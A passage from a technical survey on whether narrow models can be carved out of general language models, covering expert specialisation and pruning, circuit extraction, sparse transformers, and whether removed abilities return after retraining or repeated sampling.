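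Other studies describe experts as specialising in something much narrower than a subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to write a short description of each of several hundred experts, then checked whether the description predicted which texts would activate that expert. The descriptions were usually accurate. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, and another completed the endings of chemical names. The bracket-closing expert would be useful for both physics and maths papers, so it doesn't belong to either subject.

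In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a single expert handles many unrelated small topics. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one subject should have all its features in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller open model, so experts were more coherent than chance but far from specialising in one domain.

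Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce experts that don't specialise by domain. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several with little interference, much as overlapping features can share neurons. Load balancing may also discourage domain experts. If a training batch contains only a few documents, the load-balancing penalty pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts, which splits its subject among them.

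Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the most useful attempt to reconcile these findings by looking inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, they scored individual neurons in six models based on each neuron's activation, its effect on the expert's output, and the weight the router gives the expert. For each type of text, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

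These neurons were spread unevenly over mixed experts. For a typical domain, between 13% and 23% of experts contained significantly more than their share of the neurons selected for that domain alone, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also tended to send the domain's text to these experts. So an expert can partly specialize in one topic and still contain neurons for several others, which would explain why both sides find supporting evidence.

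Whole experts are rather crude units for carving, because keeping an expert for its maths neurons also keeps whatever else it contains. Choosing neurons within experts might produce a narrower model, but Zhou, Zheng and colleagues used their scores to preserve several domains at once, not to isolate one. Multiple-choice and free-text versions of the same kind of content also shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, so a mask built from exam questions might partly select neurons for the question format rather than the subject.

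### Training experts to work in groups

If experts are mixed partly because of how training distributes tokens, different training might separate them. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tested this with a 14-billion-parameter model with 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. Each token uses eight of the 127 routed experts. During training, the router must select experts for all the tokens in a document from the same pool.

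The pool depends on the average routing probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability of expert $i$ for token $t$, the pool $\mathcal{D}$ contains the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D}=\text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

The model then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}}p_t(j)}\quad\text{for } i\in\mathcal{D}$$

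Suppose a tiny Python document has three tokens, the pool holds two experts, and each token uses one.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| def | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ( | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| return | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. An ordinary model would send the bracket to expert 3, which might handle brackets in every kind of text. Under EMO's rule, expert 3 is unavailable, so the bracket goes to expert 2. Over many documents, the experts that serve code should therefore learn to handle brackets too. The method doesn't need subject labels because it assumes that most documents stay within one domain.

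Two details made this work. The researchers calculated the load-balancing penalty over many more documents at once, so that it spread different documents across the experts without splitting up each document. They also chose each document's pool size at random, from eight experts to all of them. In smaller trials, models trained with a fixed pool of 32 did worse with other numbers of experts.

After training on a trillion tokens, the full EMO model performed about as well as a standard model with the same architecture and data. It scored 42.8% on MMLU against 42.4%, but was slightly behind on the other four sets of tests. When the researchers kept only 25% of the experts, selected for one domain at a time, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. When they kept 12.5%, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss would leave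 the standard model barely better than chance.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also grouped tokens by the experts they were routed to. The standard model's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's were subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews.

The researchers also took a standard model already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the shared-pool rule only during the last 50 billion tokens of training. The table compares MMLU scores for this model and EMO, both without fine-tuning.

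| Experts kept | EMO | Shared pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Starting late was less effective, but it still appears to have made the model much easier to divide than ordinary training did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to divide an existing model, because the extra stage used only about 5% as many tokens as the original training.

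These results show that a group of EMO's experts can work alone in its own domain, but not that it is incapable outside that domain. Wang, Bhagia and Min never tested, for example, how well the experts selected for maths answer biology questions. Their closest test used experts selected for MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects. These subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, which the researchers take as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. This suggests that a small subset can't cover everything, but it doesn't show which abilities a maths subset has lost.

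The paper nevertheless proposes switching off groups of experts to control what a model can do. A service for children could exclude the experts associated with gambling or adult content, and a developer could make biomedical knowledge available only in some settings. This approach, or moving hazardous knowledge into experts added for that purpose, might work for a company that keeps the full model on its own servers. Anyone who had all the weights could switch the experts back on. Releasing only some of the weights would prevent that, but the attention heads and the shared expert would still come from the general model.

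EMO's design could make a carved-out model either safer or less safe. If each pool has its own copy of common skills, an engineer can remove other domains without damaging the one the model needs. But those skills may also help the model relearn the removed domains. Only retraining carved-out models on the removed domains could show which effect is larger, and the researchers fine-tuned each model only on the domain it was meant to serve.

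### Why standard models gave different results

DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained with shared pools, yet it lost almost no performance when Dong and colleagues deleted half its experts. The standard model in the EMO study lost much of its performance when experts were removed. The selection method doesn't explain the difference, because Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried EASY-EP, Dong and colleagues' method, on their standard model. It beat simple router-based selection when they kept many experts, but performance still fell sharply as they kept fewer.

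Part of the explanation is how many experts each study removed. The largest losses in the EMO study came from keeping a quarter of the experts or fewer. When Dong and colleagues kept a quarter, DeepSeek-R1's average score fell from 67.2% to 45.2%. Its AIME score fell only to 72.8%, but its score in medicine fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. The same cut lowered DeepSeek-V3-0324's average much less, from 54.1% to 49.2%. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages the ability to produce long chains of reasoning, which R1 relies on more.

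Size probably matters as well. A quarter of DeepSeek-R1 is about 168 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the whole standard model in the EMO study. A model that large may have several experts that can do similar work, so losing some does less harm. DeepSeek-R1 also has twice as many experts per layer, which may let each one specialise more. Dong and colleagues point to earlier findings that a model with eight experts per layer routed mainly by syntax.

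The tests also differ. DeepSeek-R1 had to write out solutions to hard problems, and EASY-EP could use the model's written answers to choose the experts. The EMO study relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, on which even its full models did only moderately well, so a 10-point loss is not equivalent in the two studies. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train standard models with different sizes and numbers of experts, prune them all to the same share of experts, and give them the same tests.

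## Can a circuit be extracted and run on its own?

Whole experts are coarse units to carve out of a model, so an engineer might look for smaller ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, have spent years isolating smaller parts called circuits. A circuit that worked on its own would be a very narrow model.

To find a circuit, researchers usually pick a task with a clear right answer, write many prompts for it from a few templates, and ablate parts of the model to see which ones matter. They then ablate everything else and check whether the remaining parts still do the task.

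### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They tested it on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom sat down to eat, Tom passed the salt to". The correct next word is "Anna", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

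Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only the part of the model they were studying. If the model's preference for the right name fell, the head mattered to that part. They then looked for earlier heads that fed into that head.

The circuit has 26 heads and works in three main steps. Some heads detect that Tom appears twice. Others use this to steer the attention of later heads away from Tom. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

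To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with average values. They then measured the logit difference, the raw score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, or 87% as much. Researchers call this agreement with the full model "faithfulness".

The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so a passage that repeats both names should cause mistakes. When they added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

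But these 26 heads can't run as a small model on their own. Wang and colleagues left every feed-forward network in place, and the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

### Automated search

Finding circuits by hand takes a lot of work, so later researchers automated the search. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods, which look for connections instead of whole heads. A connection carries one component's output to a later component through the residual stream, and GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of them.

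ACDC, from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards, dropping each connection whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. A faster method uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal instead of rerunning the model, much as Michaud and colleagues did for ablation scores. Edge pruning, from 2024, gives each connection a mask value and uses gradient descent to adjust all the values together to keep few connections while preserving performance.

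Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, trained masks over both weights and connections. Their method, DiscoGP, combines three goals:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term is low when the circuit gives the same answers as the full model. The second is low when the rest of the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The third is low when the circuit is small. The two $\lambda$ values weight the second and third terms. The second term favors a circuit that the model needs for the task, and the ablation score has no similar term.

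### What replaces the deleted parts

A circuit's score depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. For example, an attention head might output 4 or 6 depending on which name comes next. Its average output over a set of prompts, 5, signals that a name comes next.

| Replacement | Head's output | Information that later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None |
| Average over the prompts | 5 | A name comes next |
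| Value from another prompt | 4 or 6 | A name comes next, but perhaps the wrong one |

Wang and colleagues used averages because zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a head's usual output. Yu and colleagues argue instead that a circuit should work when everything else contributes nothing, because replacement values often keep traces of the original input. When they ran circuits from earlier methods this way, performance often fell to nearly random, while the rest of the model could still do the task fairly well.

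A carved-out circuit can run on its own only if it can produce the replacement values itself. An engineer can store a single fixed average as a constant. But Wang and colleagues calculated a separate average for each sentence template and token position, so a standalone version of their circuit would need information about which template each prompt uses. Values from another prompt are even harder to supply, because someone has to run the full model to get them.

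Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect object circuit with several variations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose from the original 87% to well over 100%, which means the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using values from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores.

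The circuit's score even depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

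Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny model that researchers had built from a known program. One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zero makes the model fail. Whether the connection is needed depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task. It does for a carved model, which has to do everything itself.

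### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying. They suggest that dropout during training may have produced these backups.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of self-repair with a simple model. Let $u$ be the input, $x$ the output of one component, and $f$ the output of a backup that depends on both. The final output is

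$$y=x+f(x,u)$$

Normally $x$ equals $u$ and the backup adds nothing, so $y=u$. If an engineer sets $x$ to zero, the backup supplies $u$ and the output stays the same. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output, so both have ablation scores of zero and pruning could delete them both, as with the two copies of a Python routine in the toy example. A backup can also keep someone from removing a dangerous skill, because deleting the component that normally performs it may have no effect.

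Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by about the same amount. This held for random sets of heads, but a search for difficult cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model with logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. So even this carefully studied circuit can respond very differently from the full model when both lose the same heads.

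### Several circuits for one behaviour

A model can also contain several circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues found one circuit with DiscoGP, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They replaced deleted connections with zeros, so the rest of the model could not contribute to the circuits' output. On the indirect object task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each got every answer right. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in the two combined.

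The same thing happened on the other common test tasks. On a task involving Python documentation, two circuits scored 98.9% and 100% with an overlap of 11%. Only 11 connections appeared in all twenty circuits the researchers found for the indirect object task.

Those 11 connections still gave over 90% accuracy on their own, and Chen and colleagues then found a three-connection circuit that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first feed-forward network and one late attention head to the output. That head appears to be one that Wang and colleagues had found made the right answer less likely in the full model.

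A plausible explanation is that the tiny circuit uses a shortcut. The isolated head gets no information about which words matter, so it should attend to every word equally and lower the score of each name it finds. Tom appears twice, so Tom's score falls further, leaving Anna with the higher score. If that is right, the circuit gets the answer in a way that the full model may never use. As with masks on random networks, the search can create a skill instead of finding one the model already uses. Chen and colleagues' own theory of why so many circuits exist is a version of the subset-sum argument for random networks.

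The circuits aren't independent backups, however. Removing either of the two large circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. The few connections they share may be especially important. Testing connections one at a time can miss their importance. Removing any one of the tiny circuit's three connections left the full model at least 99.8% accurate, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

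Having several circuits that can perform the same task is a serious problem for explaining how a model works. It may be less of a problem for carving out a subnetwork, because an engineer needs only one circuit that works and could choose the one least useful for other tasks.

### Parts that serve several tasks

An extracted circuit may be less narrow than intended if its parts also serve other tasks. The indirect object circuit, for example, includes induction heads, which researchers had already found to help models continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", these heads help the model predict "Curie". In the indirect object task, their output helps mark the position of the repeated name. A subnetwork that keeps them for that task therefore also keeps at least part of what the model needs to continue repeated sequences.

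Simple logic problems allow a more controlled test. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs. Some proofs needed only one rule, for example to prove "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. Others combined rules, for example to prove "(p and q) or r" from those same proofs.

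The researchers extracted circuits for both kinds of proof and looked for components that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. In a model whose weights were mostly zero, switching off these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs but left accuracy on single rules mostly intact. This suggests the model handles combined proofs by adding components to the ones it uses for single rules. If a model's Python skills are built the same way, a carved-out model that keeps the advanced skills will also keep the basic skills they build on, including any that other subjects share.

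Tied scores can make two circuits appear to share more than they do. When Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with a sparse one, the two seemed to use many of the same attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule determined which of them were included. When the researchers broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.

### Models with few connections

Training can make circuits smaller. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes a way to train models in which almost all weights are zero. They start with an ordinary network and, after every training step, keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction they keep shrinks during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.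 With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread one concept over many other neurons, which should reduce superposition.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. They fixed every part outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. An engineer could store these averages as constants, so these circuits are closer to standalone models than the indirect object circuit is.

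At any given loss on the tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They were sufficient for the tasks, since they still worked when the rest of the model was fixed at its average values. They were also necessary, since removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged the model's performance.

Some circuits are simple enough to follow by hand. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

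Another circuit decides whether to close one list or two nested ones by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average. Long lists did make the full model fail, and ordinary models of similar ability failed on them too.

Two of the paper's own checks show the limits of these results. The circuits performed much worse when the researchers replaced deleted parts with values drawn at random from ordinary text instead of with averages. The circuits' parts also do more than one job. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine.

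Sparse models also need far more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. Current chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. The researchers had trouble keeping models easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

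They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a bridge at each layer that translates each model's internal activity into the other's. In one test, they found the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results may help researchers understand or steer an ordinary model, but the bridge doesn't turn any part of it into a separate working system.

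### Single weights and sparse factors

Two papers from 2026 extend this approach. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied what individual weights do across all of a model's training text, without choosing a task first. They removed one weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied.

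Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only inside quotation marks recovers 0.009 of this increase, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.001, the rule "inside quotation marks" describes the weight well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required that restoring a weight where its rule applied recover at least 75% of the increase, and that restoring it elsewhere recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

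On new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. A list of what each weight does would be very useful for carving out subnetworks, because it would cover abilities that nobody thought to test. Even in the best case, such a list would currently leave out most of the nonzero weights.

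The other paper tackles the cost of sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a model that somebody has already trained and replace each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, $A$ and $B$. For an input $h$,

$$hW\approx hAB=\sum_i (hA_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}$$

Each term in the sum is a unit that reads from a few inputs through a column of $A$ and writes to a few outputs through a row of $B$. Researchers can switch these units off one at a time, as they do with neurons.

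Such units might separate skills that neurons can't, because each unit can combine several neurons. In the earlier example with three features and two neurons, no choice of neurons kept chemistry and removed cookery. But a unit that computes −0.87 times neuron 1 plus 0.5 times neuron 2 gives 0.87 for chemistry and zero for cookery, though it still responds to brackets.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small, then fine-tuned the remaining weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that was trained to be sparse from the start. Their method used 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion. The smaller figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so much of the saving comes from starting with weights that already worked, as with the pruned Llama models.

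In a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers replaced only one matrix. They warn that their circuits aren't unique and that their tests may miss rare cases that matter for safety.

### From single choices to a working program

A circuit for closing strings does far less than a model that writes Python. It chooses between two tokens at a point where the researchers already know that one of them comes next. To write a program of a few hundred tokens, a model has to choose from its whole vocabulary at every step, and nobody has listed all the behaviours involved.

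Small errors also add up. A circuit with a loss of 0.15 typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. If the choices were independent, it would get twenty tokens in a row right only about 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections, but they expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large and complicated.

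An engineer could try to combine the circuits for many Python behaviours into one model. Parts shared between circuits would keep the model from growing too quickly, but they would probably make it less narrow. For example, heads that match repeated names or track open brackets are useful in chemistry papers as well as in code.

Existing circuits are very narrow but can't do useful work, while the pruned version of DeepSeek-R1 could solve competition maths problems but still answered half of the medical questions. To look for something better in between, researchers could extract circuits for larger and larger collections of Python tasks, run each one with the rest of the model deleted, and measure how well it writes programs and what it can do in other subjects. If ability in other subjects grew along with programming ability, cutting a model into smaller parts would not be enough to make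 it narrow.

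## Would a carved model lack general and dangerous abilities?

Michaud and colleagues left open whether a general model's breadth comes from many task-specific circuits or from one general method. Whether programming ability can grow without ability in other subjects depends on the answer. If general models rely on one method, a strong Python model may lack little except facts about other subjects.

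### Many circuits or one general method

Part of the case for separate circuits comes from how models improve. As developers train larger networks on more data, average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, but some individual skills appear quite suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains both patterns by supposing that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, and that models learn the most frequently used chunks first.

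A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a share $p_k$ of all tokens requires the $k$-th most common skill, where $p_k=Ak^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that lacking the skill adds the same loss $c$ on each of those tokens. A model with only the $n$ most common skills then has an excess loss of

$$\Delta L(n)=c\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{cA}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, doubling the number of skills halves the excess loss. Each skill is learned abruptly, but there are so many that the average loss looks smooth.

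The prediction held on toy datasets, but this is weaker evidence about language models, because a single method that improved gradually could also produce a smooth curve. The toy skills were also designed to be independent. In their later paper on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues call this one of the main limitations of the earlier task, since people usually learn complex skills by building on simpler ones.

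An experiment by Bair and colleagues gives more direct support. Switching off five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B halved its maths score but hardly changed its scores on general benchmarks.

Transfer between tasks suggests that models rely on one general method. Earlier training on ordinary text helped models learn Python from little data, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 pruned for maths could still answer half of the medical questions. General models can also handle tasks that nobody trained them on, such as a game whose rules the user has just made up, and they seem unlikely to have a ready-made circuit for such a game.

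An online essay, *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, describes the two views as the compact and ensemble hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that there are efficient general algorithms that aren't assembled from narrower ones, so improving in one domain should help in many others, including new ones. The ensemble hypothesis is that a general intelligence combines many narrow problem-solvers and usually has to learn each new domain separately.

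For humans, the essay favours the ensemble view. Damage to one brain region can leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. But in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles sight takes on other jobs, such as reading braille, which hints at a general way of learning behind the separate skills. The essay describes itself as exploratory and unconfident, and brains are an uncertain guide to transformers.

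It also allows for a mixture, in which a general system generates narrow problem-solvers as it needs them. A language model like this might have separate circuits for chemistry, which an engineer could delete, and general machinery for working out unfamiliar tasks from the prompt. Writing Python also requires that general machinery, so a model carved out for Python would keep it, and someone could restore much of the chemistry by giving the model a chemistry textbook.

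The two hypotheses predict different results for a carved Python model:

| Test | Many circuits | One general method |
|---|---|---|
| Prune harder while protecting Python | Other subjects fall to zero and Python holds up | Python and other reasoning decline together |
| Ask a chemistry problem with every needed fact in the prompt | The model fails | The model often succeeds |
| Train briefly on chemistry | It learns about as slowly as a new model | It learns quickly |

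The pruning studies described so far come closest to the first test. None included the second, although it would take few resources and would distinguish missing facts from missing reasoning.

The *RAZOR* experiments are weak evidence that a model can lose some of what it knows while keeping a general ability to solve problems. After the researchers removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on a mathematics competition fell only from 76.3% to 75.0%, and its score on LiveCodeBench from 71.9% to 69.4%. Its score on a test of graduate-level knowledge fell further, from 62.8% to 49.2%. But the researchers used texts from seven domains, including maths, code, instruction following and tool use, to choose which experts to keep, so the pattern may partly reflect what those texts covered.

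If this pattern holds more widely, a carved model could lose hazardous facts but still be able to use them when someone supplies them. The safety gained from removing the facts would then depend on how hard they are to find.

### Accuracy and coverage

All these scores measure how often a model succeeds, usually on a single attempt. A model that fails nine times out of ten scores low but still has the ability.

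Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, tested how much this matters by giving pruned models the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model gives $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

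The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With one correct answer out of four and $k=2$, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$. Averaging this estimate over all problems gives pass@k. With $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy, and with a large $k$ Song and Zheng call it coverage.

Accuracy can fall for two different reasons, as a made-up test with two problems shows. The middle columns give each model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt.

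| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Pruned, version A | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 99.7% |
| Pruned, version B | 61% | 0% | 30.5% | 50% |

The two pruned versions have the same accuracy, but version A can still solve every problem if someone keeps asking, while version B can't solve one of them no matter how many times it is asked.

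Song and Zheng pruned three mixture-of-experts models without recovery training. They removed experts, narrowed the feed-forward networks inside every expert, or deleted whole layers. They collected 2,048 answers to each of 302 maths problems and, in most cases, 512 answers to each of 339 programming problems. The table shows how much of the original coverage two of the models kept after losing half of their experts, feed-forward width or layers, averaged over four benchmarks.

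| Half removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Feed-forward width | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Layers | 9.4% | 5.4% |

GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 75.8% of its accuracy after half its experts were removed, but it could still solve about as many problems as before. Qwen kept 92.8% of its accuracy. The third model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, lost the ability to solve some problems sooner as experts were removed.

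Narrowing the feed-forward networks did far more damage than deleting experts, although the pruned models were almost the same size (18.5 billion parameters for Qwen either way). Qwen's router still picks eight experts for each token when half are deleted, so the model used about 2.9 billion parameters per token with or without the deleted experts. Narrowing the networks cut this to 2.4 billion, and deleting layers cut it to 1.7 billion. The greater damage fits the idea that every problem needs some shared machinery, but the reduced computation might explain it just as well.

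Removing half of a model's experts can therefore leave its range of abilities intact. The other two methods reduced abilities much more, but the losses were in maths and code, which the researchers were trying to preserve.

Heavier expert pruning mostly made the model succeed less often. On the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, the intact Qwen model solved 29 at least once. With 80% of its experts removed, it solved 27, including one the intact model never got right. To reach 90% of the original coverage, the intact model needed 20 attempts per problem. The model needed 22 attempts with half its experts and 1,319 with a fifth, which took about 60 times as many tokens.

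However, AIME is a weak test of coverage at this scale. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses would include the right one about 87% of the time. Models don't guess evenly, but some of the late successes could be luck, and Song and Zheng warn that a correct answer may come from faulty reasoning. The programming problems are better evidence because a program has to pass a set of tests.

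A low success rate is more reassuring when successes are hard to recognise. Someone who wants a working program can run a thousand candidates and keep the one that works. But a model that is right once in a thousand attempts may be of little use to someone who wants instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure, because they can't easily test a thousand answers.

The results also show that a few benchmarks can mislead. After losing 60% of its layers, Qwen solved nothing on three of the four benchmarks but still solved some problems on the other maths set. Pruning could also make a model unreliable on problems it had always solved. Song and Zheng split the 28 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen got right in every attempt by the length of its original answers. After they removed 30% of the feed-forward width, accuracy fell to 65.0% on the problems with shorter answers and 29.9% on those with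 longer ones, though the model still solved every problem in the longer half at least once.

Song and Zheng calculated how much coverage would remain if pruning made every problem harder by the same factor. For Qwen with 40% of its feed-forward width removed, this would have left 92.1% coverage on AIME, but the actual figure was 63.3%, so some problems had become much harder than others. Pruning may have begun to specialise the model in certain topics, which is what carving needs, but they did not check whether the lost problems shared a topic.

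The pruning aimed to preserve maths and code, so these experiments don't measure what happens to abilities outside those domains. But they show that a model can become less accurate without losing an ability. If a carved model does badly in chemistry, an evaluator should therefore check how it does over a thousand attempts.

### What breaks and returns after depth pruning

Song and Zheng did not retrain their damaged models, but an engineer carving out a model normally would, to recover lost performance. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tracked six abilities in four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters as they deleted layers and then briefly retrained the models. They deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers, choosing those that changed their input least.

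Scores for mathematics and function calling collapsed in every model. Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request, with the right details, to an outside tool such as a calendar. The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept after pruning, and then after recovery training on 1 million or 4.48 million tokens.

| Model | Function calling, pruned | After 1M | Maths, pruned | After 1M | After 4.48M |
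|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 88 | 7 | 38 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 54 | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5 | 93 | 6 | 15 | 34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 4 | 97 | 2 | 21 | 37 |

A million tokens allows at most 371 updates to the weights, from which a network with random weights would learn almost nothing useful. Most of what function calling requires must therefore have survived in the pruned models, even in the two that scored zero. Much of the early damage was to formatting. The pruned Llama model wrote a readable function call for only 6% of the prompts, so it would have failed on the rest even if it had picked the right tool.

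Maths ability recovered more slowly, perhaps because pruning had destroyed more of it or because a solution with many steps is easier to disrupt. The table probably overstates how well these abilities returned in general, because the recovery data closely resembled the tests, and for maths it came from the same benchmark's training set.

This recovery training covered all the damaged skills at once, while a carved Python model would be retrained only on Python. That might still restore some other abilities. For example, function calls look a lot like code, so training on Python could repair much of the model's ability to format them.

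The order in which abilities were lost is also a problem for carving. The skills that broke first are among those a programming assistant needs most, while instruction following held up better, keeping between 20% and 66% of its score. Deleting the layers that change their input least may make a model smaller, but it gives an engineer little control over which abilities are lost.

### Dangerous kept domains

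Even if carving worked perfectly and produced a model with only one ability, that ability could be dangerous. A model limited to Python would plausibly give less help with building weapons, but whether a narrow model does so depends entirely on the domain chosen.

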